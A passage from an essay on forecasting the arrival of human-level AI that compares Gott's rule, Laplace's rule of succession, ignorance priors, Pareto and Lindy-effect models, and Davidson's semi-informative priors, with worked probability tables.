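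The method behind the 66% figure would also have given high forecasts in earlier decades, when human-level AI didn't arrive. Suppose the number of papers had grown at 11.4% a year since 1956. A forecaster who counted papers at the end of 1966 would have given human-level AI a 99.9% chance of arriving by 2026. Ten years later, the forecast for the following decade would still have been over 66%, and it would have stayed above 66% ever since. A defender can reply that few people were writing AI papers in the 1960s. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, about 66% of all AI papers would date from the last ten years, so a forecast of arrival within ten years would have come true for most papers, despite failing in most decades.

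Caves's objection applies to sampling people as much as to sampling moments. We know roughly how many AI papers exist, so the 66% follows only if the prior probability of each final total is proportional to one over that total squared. Converted into years, this prior is the same as assuming a chance of success of about 10% a year, which is set by the growth rate of the literature and doesn't fall however many years of failure pass. There seems to be little reason to believe this without already accepting the sampling argument.

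Under what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as though they had been picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes this version from Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). For AI, the reference class could be everyone who has written an AI paper, everyone alive since 1956, or only those who have wondered when human-level AI will arrive. These groups have grown at different rates, so they give different forecasts.

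Bostrom also describes the self-indication assumption, under which your existence favours hypotheses with many observers over those with few. This has the same effect as Caves's correction for a random visitor's greater chance of finding a long process. If AI research lasts longer, more people will live during it. Self-sampling lowers the probability of large totals, but weighting each possible total by its number of observers cancels this and leaves the forecaster with their original prior. MacAskill accepts self-indication and says it neutralises the doomsday argument. Someone who agrees with him should not accept the 66% figure on the sampling argument alone.

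### The dispute over living in special times

Freddie deBoer's argument that we should not expect to live in the most important period of human existence depends on the same choice of what to count. He counted years, but also noted that about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. He gave this figure less weight because he thinks technological and economic growth slowed sharply about 50 years ago. He allowed that we could be living at a special time, but said that anyone who claims this needs extraordinary evidence.

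Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2024 that what to count depends on the event. Asteroids strike at a roughly even rate, so one should count years. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live when more people are alive, so one should count people. Alexander thought inventions should be measured against technical and economic progress, which has been much faster in recent centuries.

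Alexander estimated that world output had grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's lifetime, which means that two thirds of all economic progress by that measure has happened since deBoer was born. Alexander preferred to count proportional growth, so that a tenfold rise in crop yields counts equally whenever it happens, and this reduced the share to about 20%. A measure based on productivity gave about 15%, which he used as the chance that the most exciting advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He doubled this to get a prior of about 30% for another change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within a lifetime, since there have been two such changes so far.

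Alexander acknowledged that the 30% is rough. Two independent chances of 15% combine to about 28%, and the method assumes that the coming decades will bring about as much proportional progress as the last few did. DeBoer had lived a little over 40 years when Alexander wrote, so the estimate comes to 7% or 8% a decade. This is below the 12.5% that Gott's rule gives for human-level AI, although the two estimates are for different events, and more than 2,000 times the 1 in 30,000 that the rule gives when the count starts with the human species. The rough arithmetic doesn't undermine Alexander's main point that nobody would expect a new weapon or machine to be as likely to appear in a century of the Stone Age as in the twentieth century.

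DeBoer has since proposed a more direct test. He offered to bet Alexander that the economy would remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output and wages, according to Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*. The outcome over so short a period depends far more on what AI systems can do now than on the age of the human species.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a more careful case for doubting that we live at a special time. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he called a time influential if a person who wants to improve the long-term future can do a lot of good then with a given amount of resources. Civilisation might last for a million centuries, and only one of them can be the most influential. Even counting only the first tenth of them, the prior probability that it is the present century would be 1 in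 100,000. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if this century is the most influential as if it is not. He estimated the equivalent ratio for a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance at about 3.

MacAskill thought the claim that we live at the most important time ever was suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but a pack dealt in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time ever has grounds to suspect their own reasoning. After considering the evidence in favour, he put the claim's probability between 0.1% and 1%.

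This bears on AI because some people expect the first superintelligent AI to determine the values that govern the rest of history. If they are right, the century when it appears is very likely to be the most influential. A low prior that the present century is the most influential is then a reason to doubt that such an AI will arrive soon.

Toby Ord objected to the prior in a comment on MacAskill's post. Some events that would make a century decisive, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once, so the prior should fall over time instead of being spread evenly up to some distant date. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so a rule like Gott's gives the next century about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries. About one in 20 of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises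 the chance to about 1 in 20. He also gave a version with half these probabilities. All of these are still far above 1 in 100,000, and Ord concluded that MacAskill's argument depends almost entirely on a choice of prior that others can reasonably reject.

MacAskill answered that Ord was estimating the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while he was estimating the chance that we live at the most influential time of all. He added that Ord's method gives absurd results for claims like "I am the strongest person ever." The first human would have to give that claim a 50% chance, even if they knew that billions of people would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the strongest would add up to 75%, although one of them must be. Ord replied that he would not use the method for a superlative when the total population is known. He thought it a worse problem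 that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century simply because it assumes a very long future.

Each philosopher seems right about his own question. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasting it is closer to Ord's question. Applying the low prior on living at the most influential time to that forecast would require a further argument that the arrival of AI would decide the rest of history. In his revised paper, MacAskill uses an even lower prior and adds that people's influence has tended to grow with their knowledge, which suggests that later generations will have more influence. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

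Another commenter on the 2019 post suggested testing the priors against history. A prior spread evenly over an enormous future would have made it extremely unlikely that humans would develop farming, build the modern world and reach the Moon so early. A second reader replied that Ord's kind of prior also does poorly, because it would have led people to expect these things much sooner than they happened. MacAskill similarly complained that Ord's answer changes greatly depending on whether the count begins with the first mammals, the first humans, the industrial revolution or the first computers. His own method also gives different answers for different groups, but those answer different questions, since being the funniest person in Scotland is a different claim from being the funniest in the world. Changing the start date changes the forecast of human-level AI even though the question is the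 same.

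## Laplace's rule and other priors meant to express ignorance

Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same forecast for human-level AI as Gott's rule, but it does not assume that we observe AI research at a random moment, so the objections to random sampling don't apply to it. It assumes instead that every year of research has the same chance of success, and that we start with no idea what that chance is. The difficulty is choosing a prior, because more than one probability distribution can express that ignorance.

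### From sunrises to years of research

Laplace's original problem was to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, knowing nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. As Davidson points out, three sunrises in a row are no reason to be certain of a fourth, so the answer should be lower than the obvious estimate of 100%, the share of past days on which the sun rose.

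Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, and assumed at the outset that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* illustrates this with billiard balls. Someone rolls one ball, and its distance from the left side of the table, as a fraction of the width, stands for p. They then roll N more balls. Each is a success if it stops to the left of the first ball and a failure if it stops to the right.

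Suppose all N are failures. The first ball is then the leftmost of N + 1 balls. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the N + 2 gaps between and around them, and only one of those gaps is to the left of the first ball. So, after N failures and no successes,

P(next trial succeeds) = 1/(N + 2).

With S successes in N trials, the same reasoning gives a probability of (S + 1)/(N + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This is like having seen two extra trials before starting, one success and one failure, which Davidson calls virtual observations. For the sun, every real trial is a success, so the chance of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Laplace counted 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one.

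The chance that the next n trials all fail, after N failures, is

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it.

Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AI as of the end of 2020, counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year. The chance of 16 more failures was 65/81, or 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

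At the end of 2026, after 70 failures, the rule gives a 1/72 chance of arrival in the next year and a 10/81 chance, or 12.3%, in the next ten. Most of the fall from 20% comes from the shorter horizon, since in 2020 the rule gave 13.3% for the following ten years. The cumulative chance of arrival reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097.

### One formula from two arguments

Gott's rule gives 12.5% for the same ten years. The figures differ slightly only because Laplace's rule divides time into separate trials, and nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length for a trial. If a trial is a month, there have been 840 failures and 120 trials remain, so the chance is 120/961, or 12.49%. With k trials a year, it is 10k/(80k + 1). As k grows, the 1 becomes negligible and the chance approaches 10/80, Gott's figure. In general, after t years without success, the chance of at least n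 more approaches t/(t + n).

Laplace's rule and Gott's rule agree because they weight long and short waits in the same way, so they are not independent support for the same number. Before any trials, Laplace's uniform prior gives a 1/(N + 1) chance that the first N trials all fail. The chance of a wait longer than N thus falls roughly as 1/N, and the density over total waits falls as one over the square of the wait. Caves showed that Gott's rule needs this same prior once we know the age of a process. Anyone who thinks this weighting is wrong for AI should therefore reject both arguments.

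### What the rule implied in 1956

Davidson's main objection is that the rule's initial probability of success is too high. Before the first trial, N is 0 and the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% (10/11) chance of arriving within ten. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and the uniform prior leaves this knowledge out.

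Davidson thinks 70 years of failure have corrected only part of the early optimism of Laplace's rule. Under the rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but a sensible forecaster would have had another reason for doubt before the work began. Lowering the chance for the first year to something reasonable also lowers the chance for the coming decade.

Davidson gave more examples in a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons. It would have given the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. In Davidson's experience, people who apply the rule to unprecedented events nearly always overestimate how likely those events are. Davidson makes an exception for cases like Christianity,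 where 2,000 years of survival are the main reason to expect it to last. Seventy years of AI research is not long enough to put AI in that category, since a forecaster in 1956 could reasonably have expected human-level AI to take a century or more.

The rule's early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial:

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, judged in 1956 | Chance by the end of 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
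|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |

With monthly trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first month, which is much more optimistic than a 50% chance in the first year. Uniform priors over the monthly and annual chances therefore represent different beliefs about AI, although both are meant to express ignorance.

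The last column suggests this no longer matters much, but that is true only if human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually. Zabell (1989) recounts a related difficulty that the philosopher C. D. Broad raised. If an urn holds n balls and the first m drawn are all black, the rule gives a chance of (m + 1)/(n + 1) that every ball is black. This is small unless m is a large share of n, so no ordinary amount of evidence can make a universal law probable. Philosophers of the time saw this as a serious setback for Laplace's attempt to justify induction by probability. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call it the confirmation problem and say it has troubled many formal theories of induction.

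For AI, the universal law would be that every year of research fails to produce AGI. Laplace's rule assigns this law zero probability, however many failures there have been. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had instead put a 10% probability on AGI being impossible and used Laplace's rule for the other 90%. Seventy straight failures would be certain if AGI were impossible but would have only a 1/71 chance under Laplace's rule. By the end of 2026, updating with Bayes' rule would have raised the probability of impossibility to 89% and cut the chance of AGI arriving by 2036 to 1.4%. With monthly rather than yearly trials, that chance would be 0.13%.

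Neither figure is a sensible forecast. Both result from the high chance of success that the rule assigns to the early years, which makes 70 years of failure look like very strong evidence that AGI cannot be built. Davidson likewise notes that a starting chance much above 1 in 100 a year leads to very large shifts towards believing AGI is impossible, and takes this as a reason to start lower.

### Removing the trials

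In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) try to remove the rule's dependence on trial length. In their example, two seismologists estimate the chance that an imaginary region with no earthquakes in the past ten years will go another ten without one. One treats the past decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer falls towards 50%.

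Sevilla and Erdil replace the chance per trial with a rate, λ, the average number of events per year in continuous time. If no event has occurred in T years, they recommend

P(no event in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T).

For AI, with T = 70 and t = 10, the formula gives a probability of no arrival of 1/(1 + 1/7), or 87.5%. The chance of arrival is 12.5%, as before, because the formula is Gott's rule in another form. If S events have occurred over a fixed period, the right-hand side is raised to the power S + 1.

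This fixes the problem of units, so two forecasters who have seen the same 70 years of failure now agree whether they count in months or decades. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the formula is still too optimistic early on. They warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. One month after AI research began, the formula would have given a 92% (12/13) chance of success within a year.

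The choice of prior matters less once there have been some successes. Sevilla and Erdil used several rules to estimate the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile in the next seven and a half years. Using the three most recent earthquakes, a prior that does not depend on units gave 62%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the same prior gave 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 60%. No attempt to build human-level AI has succeeded yet, so the prior has far more influence on that forecast.

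### Whether ignorance picks out one prior

Laplace's uniform prior applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works well for the six faces of a die, but it can give conflicting probabilities for continuous quantities, because we can describe the same possibilities in several ways.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the best-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a radius and then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle.

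The same problem arises for AI. A contributor to *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that a uniform prior over a probability assumes something special about probabilities, as opposed to odds or the logarithm of the odds. A forecaster could also spread belief evenly over the average wait for success, which is one divided by the annual chance. After 70 years of failure, these choices give very different forecasts:

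| What the forecaster treats as equally likely at every value | Chance by the end of 2036 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of success, from 0 to 1 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 2097 |
| Odds of success in a year, from 0 upwards | 12.7% | 2095 |
| Average wait, from 1 to 1,000 years | 2.7% | about 2354 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0% | never |

The third forecaster starts with about half their belief on average waits of more than 500 years, where Laplace's prior puts only 0.2%. The limit of 1,000 years is also arbitrary, and a higher one would lower the forecast further. The last row, known as the Haldane prior, returns the naive estimate that something which has never happened has no chance of happening, so a single failed year would have ruled out AGI for good.

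The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a method that gives equivalent priors however we describe the unknown quantity. For a chance p, the Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Davidson says this reflects the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. The prior is equivalent to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, while Laplace's has one of each. With fewer virtual observations, the real failures count for more.

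If v is the number of virtual successes and the trials are short, the chance of at least n more years without success, after t years, is

[t/(t + n)]^v.

Setting v = 1 gives Gott's rule. With v = ½, the chance of ten more years without human-level AI is √(70/80), or 93.5%, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is 6.5%. The median further wait is the n for which √(70/(70 + n)) = ½. This is 210 years, three times the time already spent, which puts the 50% date in 2236.

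The hazard rate after t years of failure is v/t, which with v = ½ is currently 1 in 140 a year. The median wait from now is 210 years, because the rate falls with each further year of failure. If the rate stayed at 1 in 140, the median would be only 97 years.

Davidson's main objection also applies to Jeffreys's prior, which still gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year and an 82% chance in the first ten. Jeffreys's method was meant to remove one arbitrary choice, but it gives different answers for the same 70 failures depending on how the investigator planned to collect the evidence. The figures above assume a plan to watch AI research for a fixed number of years and count the successes. If the plan is to continue until the first success, which describes AI research better, the method puts so much weight on probabilities near zero that a run of failures leads to the 0% in the last row of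 the table.

### The case for scale invariance

Another approach uses Jaynes's condition that a forecast should not depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil consider this the natural requirement for someone who knows only that a rate is above zero. If changing the unit multiplies every rate λ by a constant c, the prior density f must satisfy c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c. Only a density proportional to 1/λ does so. It gives the same weight to rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 a year as to rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

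This prior seems to describe ignorance better than Laplace's, which puts 90% of its weight on annual chances above 10%. But it gives no usable forecast for AI, because its weight on rates near zero is infinite and stays infinite until the first success, however many years pass. The formula then gives a 100% chance that success will never come, which Sevilla and Erdil call absurd.

Sevilla and Erdil get round this by adding a virtual success, which they justify in two ways. The first is to take Laplace's rule and let the trials shrink to zero length, but this only carries over the virtual success already in Laplace's prior. The second is a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with short computer programs. They consider only programs that print k zeros, each standing for a failure, and then ones forever. In a standard code for whole numbers, such a program gets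 a weight of about 1/k², which again leads to Gott's rule.

The second justification depends on which code is used. Some codes are more compact for large numbers and give weights of about 1/(k × (log k)²). After 70 years, these weights would give human-level AI about a 3% chance of arriving within ten years if each zero stood for a year, and about 1.3% if it stood for a day. The argument also leaves out the program that prints zeros forever, which would gain weight with every failure if it were included. Rathmanner and Hutter regard Solomonoff's full theory as a solution to the confirmation problem, but Sevilla and Erdil's shortened version assumes, as Laplace did, that success will come eventually.

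Under scale invariance, units do not matter, so the chance of lasting from age t to age t + n can depend only on the ratio between the two ages. Chances over successive periods must also multiply. For example, the chance of lasting until the age has grown sixfold must equal the chance of lasting until it has doubled, times the chance of then lasting until it has tripled. The only smooth formula that meets both conditions is [t/(t + n)]^v, and the argument does not determine v, which can be any positive number. The chance that AI arrives in the forecast period is 6.5% with v = ½, 12.5% with v = 1, and 23.4% with v = 2.

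### Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast

Durations that follow this formula have a Pareto distribution with exponent v, where v describes the chance of lasting beyond a given time and the density falls one power faster. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed such a distribution for AI in *Predicting AGI*. One of their three reasons was dimensional analysis, the kind of reasoning about units that leads to the formula above.

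Another argument relied on a connection with stable distributions. The sum of many independent quantities of the same kind tends towards one of a small family of distributions called stable. The normal distribution is the most familiar, and the others have long tails of the Pareto kind. If progress towards AGI consists of many separate problems, and the time each takes has infinite variance, the total time will have such a tail. If the variance is finite, the total will be close to normal. The argument therefore derives a long tail for the total time from long tails for the individual problems, but doesn't explain why the individual problems should have them.

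The third justification was Laplace's rule itself, in a version that assumes a constant but unknown hazard rate. Unlike the other two, it fixes the exponent at 1, but it also has the early optimism that Davidson criticised.

Fallenstein and Mennen used the distribution to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, not when AGI would arrive. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) release notice for the work, quotes their comparison with an aircraft, in which they were predicting when AI would start taxiing to the runway rather than when it would take off.

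Forecasting when the path to AGI will become clear, rather than when AGI will arrive, answers an objection to the Pareto distribution. Under that distribution the hazard rate is always highest right now, which makes little sense for an event that would give years of warning. It makes more sense for a discovery that shows the way forward, which could come at any time. Davidson gives similar advice about settling Mars, suggesting a forecast of the first unmistakable signs. The drawback is that the event is less definite. People can largely agree on whether AGI existed in 2013, but they may not agree on when the path to it became clear. A forecaster who thinks that enlarging today's AI systems will be enough would say the path is already clear, and would have no further use for the distribution.

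An AI-generated abstract of the paper gives a 13% chance that taxiing begins within 30 years and a 20% chance that it begins between 40 and 90 years from now. The 13% is probably a mistake for 33%, because the two figures cannot both come from one Pareto distribution. The hazard rate of a Pareto distribution falls over time, so a 13% chance in the first 30 years would leave at most about a 17% chance for the later period. With an exponent of 1 and about 60 years already elapsed, the formula gives 33% and 20%.

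Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. A Pareto distribution with a median 70 years ahead and an exponent of 1 puts 12.5% of its probability in the next ten years, compared with about 1% for a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 30 years. But the conclusion also depends on the exponent, and they acknowledged that their evidence was fairly weak.

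### When a long wait points to a longer one

Under all of these Pareto priors, the longer AI research goes without success, the longer we should expect to keep waiting. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) examines when this pattern, known as the Lindy effect, should occur. In the broad sense, the term means that expected remaining life grows with age, and in the narrow sense, that expected remaining life equals age.

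"On average" can refer to the mean or the median, and Ord shows that the two versions are incompatible. The exponent is 2 if the mean remaining wait always equals the age, and 1 if the median does. For AI, the mean version gives a 23.4% chance of arrival by the end of 2036, and the median version gives 12.5%. The informal claim that something 70 years old should last about another 70 is therefore too vague to choose between forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly two.

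Ord shows that the effect does not require things to grow more robust as they survive shocks, a property the writer Nassim Taleb linked to it. A radioactive atom does not become more stable with time, but if we do not know which isotope it is, each hour without a decay is evidence that it is a long-lived one, just as each silent press of the button was evidence for tails.

Ord works this out for a constant hazard rate that is equally likely to have any value between 0 and some maximum K. Averaged over all these rates, the chance of lasting at least t years is

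(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

When Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt) and Gott's rule follows. After 70 years of AI research, Kt is large only if K is well above 1 in 70 a year. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is 12.4% if K is 10% a year, 7.3% if K is 2%, and 4.3% if K is 1%. So a forecaster who was confident in 1956 that the annual chance could not exceed 1% should not use Gott's rule yet, because they would have largely expected 70 years of failure and learned little from it.

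The hazard rate does not have to be constant either. Suppose it grows in proportion to time raised to the power β, and we are unsure only about its overall size. Ord finds that the wait still has a Pareto tail, with an exponent of β + 1. If the hazard rate rises by the same amount with each year of AI research, β is 1 and the exponent is 2. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is then 23.4%, and the median further wait is 29 years. That wait still lengthens with each year of failure, even though the underlying hazard rate is rising.

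The exponent of ½ that Jeffreys's prior implies also arises in a model by Taleb, in which something's health drifts up and down at random until it falls below a fatal level. Survival times then have a Pareto tail with exponent ½, and the median remaining life is three times the current age. This offers little support for using ½ for AI. Applied to AI, the model would imply that the field is as likely to move away from its goal as towards it each year, but researchers mostly build on what they already know.

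Ord distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, seen in the recorded lifetimes of many similar things, from an epistemic one, which exists only in a forecaster's reasonable estimates. There has been only one effort to build human-level AI, so only the epistemic kind can apply. Ord notes that experiments cannot really refute it, and he thinks it is better to ask which priors, models and evidence produce it.

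Under two conditions, further failures stop lengthening the expected wait. The first is a minimum hazard rate. If a forecaster is certain that AI research has at least a 1% chance of success each year, their expected wait eventually stops growing. The second is exponential growth in the hazard rate. If the chance of success rose in step with the number of AI papers, the growth would cancel out the evidence from past failures, and the forecast for the next decade would be 66%, the same as from sampling evenly over papers.

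## Adding an initial estimate of difficulty

Laplace's rule gives early estimates that are too high. Davidson corrects this by keeping the rule's method but letting the forecaster choose the starting probability. With Davidson's preferred starting probability, the estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 12.3% to 2.6%.

### The four inputs

The forecaster has to choose:

- **A start date**, from which failures count as evidence. Davidson mainly uses 1956.
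- **A trial**, meaning one unit of effort that might produce AGI. Here it is a calendar year, although Davidson also defines trials by research effort and computing power.
- **A first-trial probability**, the chance that the first trial succeeds. It is convenient to write this as 1/N.
- **A number of virtual successes**, v, which sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

Each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. The first-trial probability and the number of virtual successes together determine a beta distribution, which describes how the forecaster's belief is spread over values of p between 0 and 1. The first-trial probability is the mean of this distribution. More virtual successes concentrate the distribution around its mean, while fewer shift weight towards 0 and 1. Laplace's uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior are both beta distributions with a mean of 1/2.

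Davidson's central estimate for the first-trial probability is 1/300, based on how often comparable projects succeed. With one virtual success, this estimate puts 26% of the forecaster's initial belief on annual chances below 1 in 1,000 and 5% on annual chances above 1 in 100.

Virtual observations make the update easy to derive. A first-trial probability of 1/N with v virtual successes is like having already seen v successes in v × N trials. After n real failures, there are still v successes, but now in v × N + n trials. The estimated chance of success in the next trial, E(p), is the share of successes:

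E(p) = v/(v × N + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. In the central case, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Adding 70 real failures lowers the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/370.

With one virtual success, the chance over several years is also simple. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. The numerators and denominators cancel, as they did for Laplace, so the chance that the next k trials all fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k). Therefore

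P(success in the next k trials) = k/(N − 1 + n + k).

When n is 0, the chance of success reaches 50% at k = N − 1, so a forecaster who starts at 1/300 gets a median wait of 299 years.

The formula is Gott's rule with N − 1 years added to the project's age. In the central case, it gives AI research the same forecast that Gott's rule would give a 369-year-old project.

Unlike Laplace's rule, this method doesn't depend on the length of a trial, as long as the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability based on a fixed period. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years would use a first-trial probability of 1/181 if a trial is a year and 1/2,161 if it is a month. Both give a 3.8% chance of arrival by the end of 2036.

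### What 70 years of failure changes

Davidson considers first-trial probabilities from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. The table compares them with Laplace's 1/2, using one virtual success and a start date of 1956.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years, judged in 1956 | Chance by the end of 2036, judged at the end of 2026 | 50% chance by | Davidson's figure for the end of 2020 to the end of 2036 |
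|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% | 2097 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 2195 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2395 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.99% | 0.93% | 3095 | 1.5% |

The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the final forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is roughly the resulting chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would put the chance by the end of 2036 at 9.6%, more than three times the central figure.

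Seventy years of failure reduce Laplace's ten-year forecast from 91% to 12.3%, but they reduce the central forecast only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The central forecast starts with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, which implies an 81% chance of 70 straight failures, so the failures are roughly what a forecaster would have expected. They hardly change the forecast of someone who started at 1/1,000.

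This undermines the common argument that human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have tried to build it for ages without success. The formula adds N and n, so each year of failure has the same effect as adding one year to the initial estimate of difficulty. The ten-year chance is below 1% only if N is more than 921, which means the forecaster thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take over 900 years. A forecaster who started with Laplace's optimism would need to see almost 1,000 years of failed AI research before their estimate fell to 1%. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5% for 2020 to 2036 must rest mainly on an expectation, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

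A low first-trial probability also makes the estimate much less sensitive to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Under Laplace's rule, an initial 10% probability of impossibility rises to 89% by the end of 2026. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it rises to only 12%, and allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of arrival by 2036 from 2.6% to 2.3%.

### How many virtual successes

How much failure lowers the estimate depends on the number of virtual successes. Davidson chooses this number by judging what size of update seems sensible. Suppose the initial annual chance is 1/100 and 50 years of research then fail. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too low, because 50 failures are not very surprising if the annual chance is 1/100. With ten, even 100 years of failure lower the estimate only to 1/110,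 which Davidson thinks is too small a change. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and would be surprised if anyone wanted a value far outside the range 0.5 to 2.

| Virtual successes | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
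| 10 | 8.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

The table shows the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of virtual successes changes the central forecast by less than half a percentage point. The choice matters more at a first-trial probability of 1/100, though the table probably overstates the difference there. A forecaster might choose 1/100 because it gives AGI about an even chance of arriving in the first century. They would need a first-trial probability of roughly 1/50 to express much the same belief with 0.5 virtual successes. Davidson finds that this adjustment removes more than half of the difference.

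The top row shows when "we have tried for ages" would be a good argument. A value of 0.1 suits someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would turn out to be either very easy or close to impossible. For that person, 70 years of failure nearly rule out "very easy", and their estimate of the annual chance of success has fallen from 1/100 to 1/800. Davidson replies that the isolated person's evidence gives no reason to expect one extreme or the other. This seems right, but it is a judgement about AI rather than a mathematical result.

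The number of virtual successes also matters more for distant dates. With an initial estimate of 1/100, Davidson's probability of AGI by 2100, as of the end of 2020, is 33% with one virtual success and 23% with half of one. With an initial estimate of 1/300, the probability that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one.

### Starting the clock earlier or later

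Under Gott's rule, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 more than doubled the chance of arrival in the next ten years. Here the same change raises the central forecast only from 2.6% to 3.0%, because the failures before 2000 had little effect on it. Davidson also considers start dates of 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work.

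| Start date | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1956 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1945 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1650 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5000 BC, every year counted equally | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Counting every year since 5000 BC equally makes the forecast probability of AGI tiny, whatever the first-trial probability. But this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as a year in the 1990s. Davidson corrects for this by giving earlier years less weight, with the average year from 1956 to 2020 counting as one trial. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 is then worth 168 trials when weighted by world population, 220 when weighted by growth in world output, and 139 when weighted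 by technological progress, measured by French output per person.

The nearly 7,000 years of history before 1956 add about two or three times as much failure as the 70 years since. The central forecast is still 1.7% under the least favourable of the three weightings. Even a forecaster who began with Laplace's 1/2 would end up between 3.3% and 4.5%. The weights are crude, and French output in Roman times is hard to measure, but any sensible weighting would count most ancient years as a small fraction of a modern one.

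### Whether research is a series of trials

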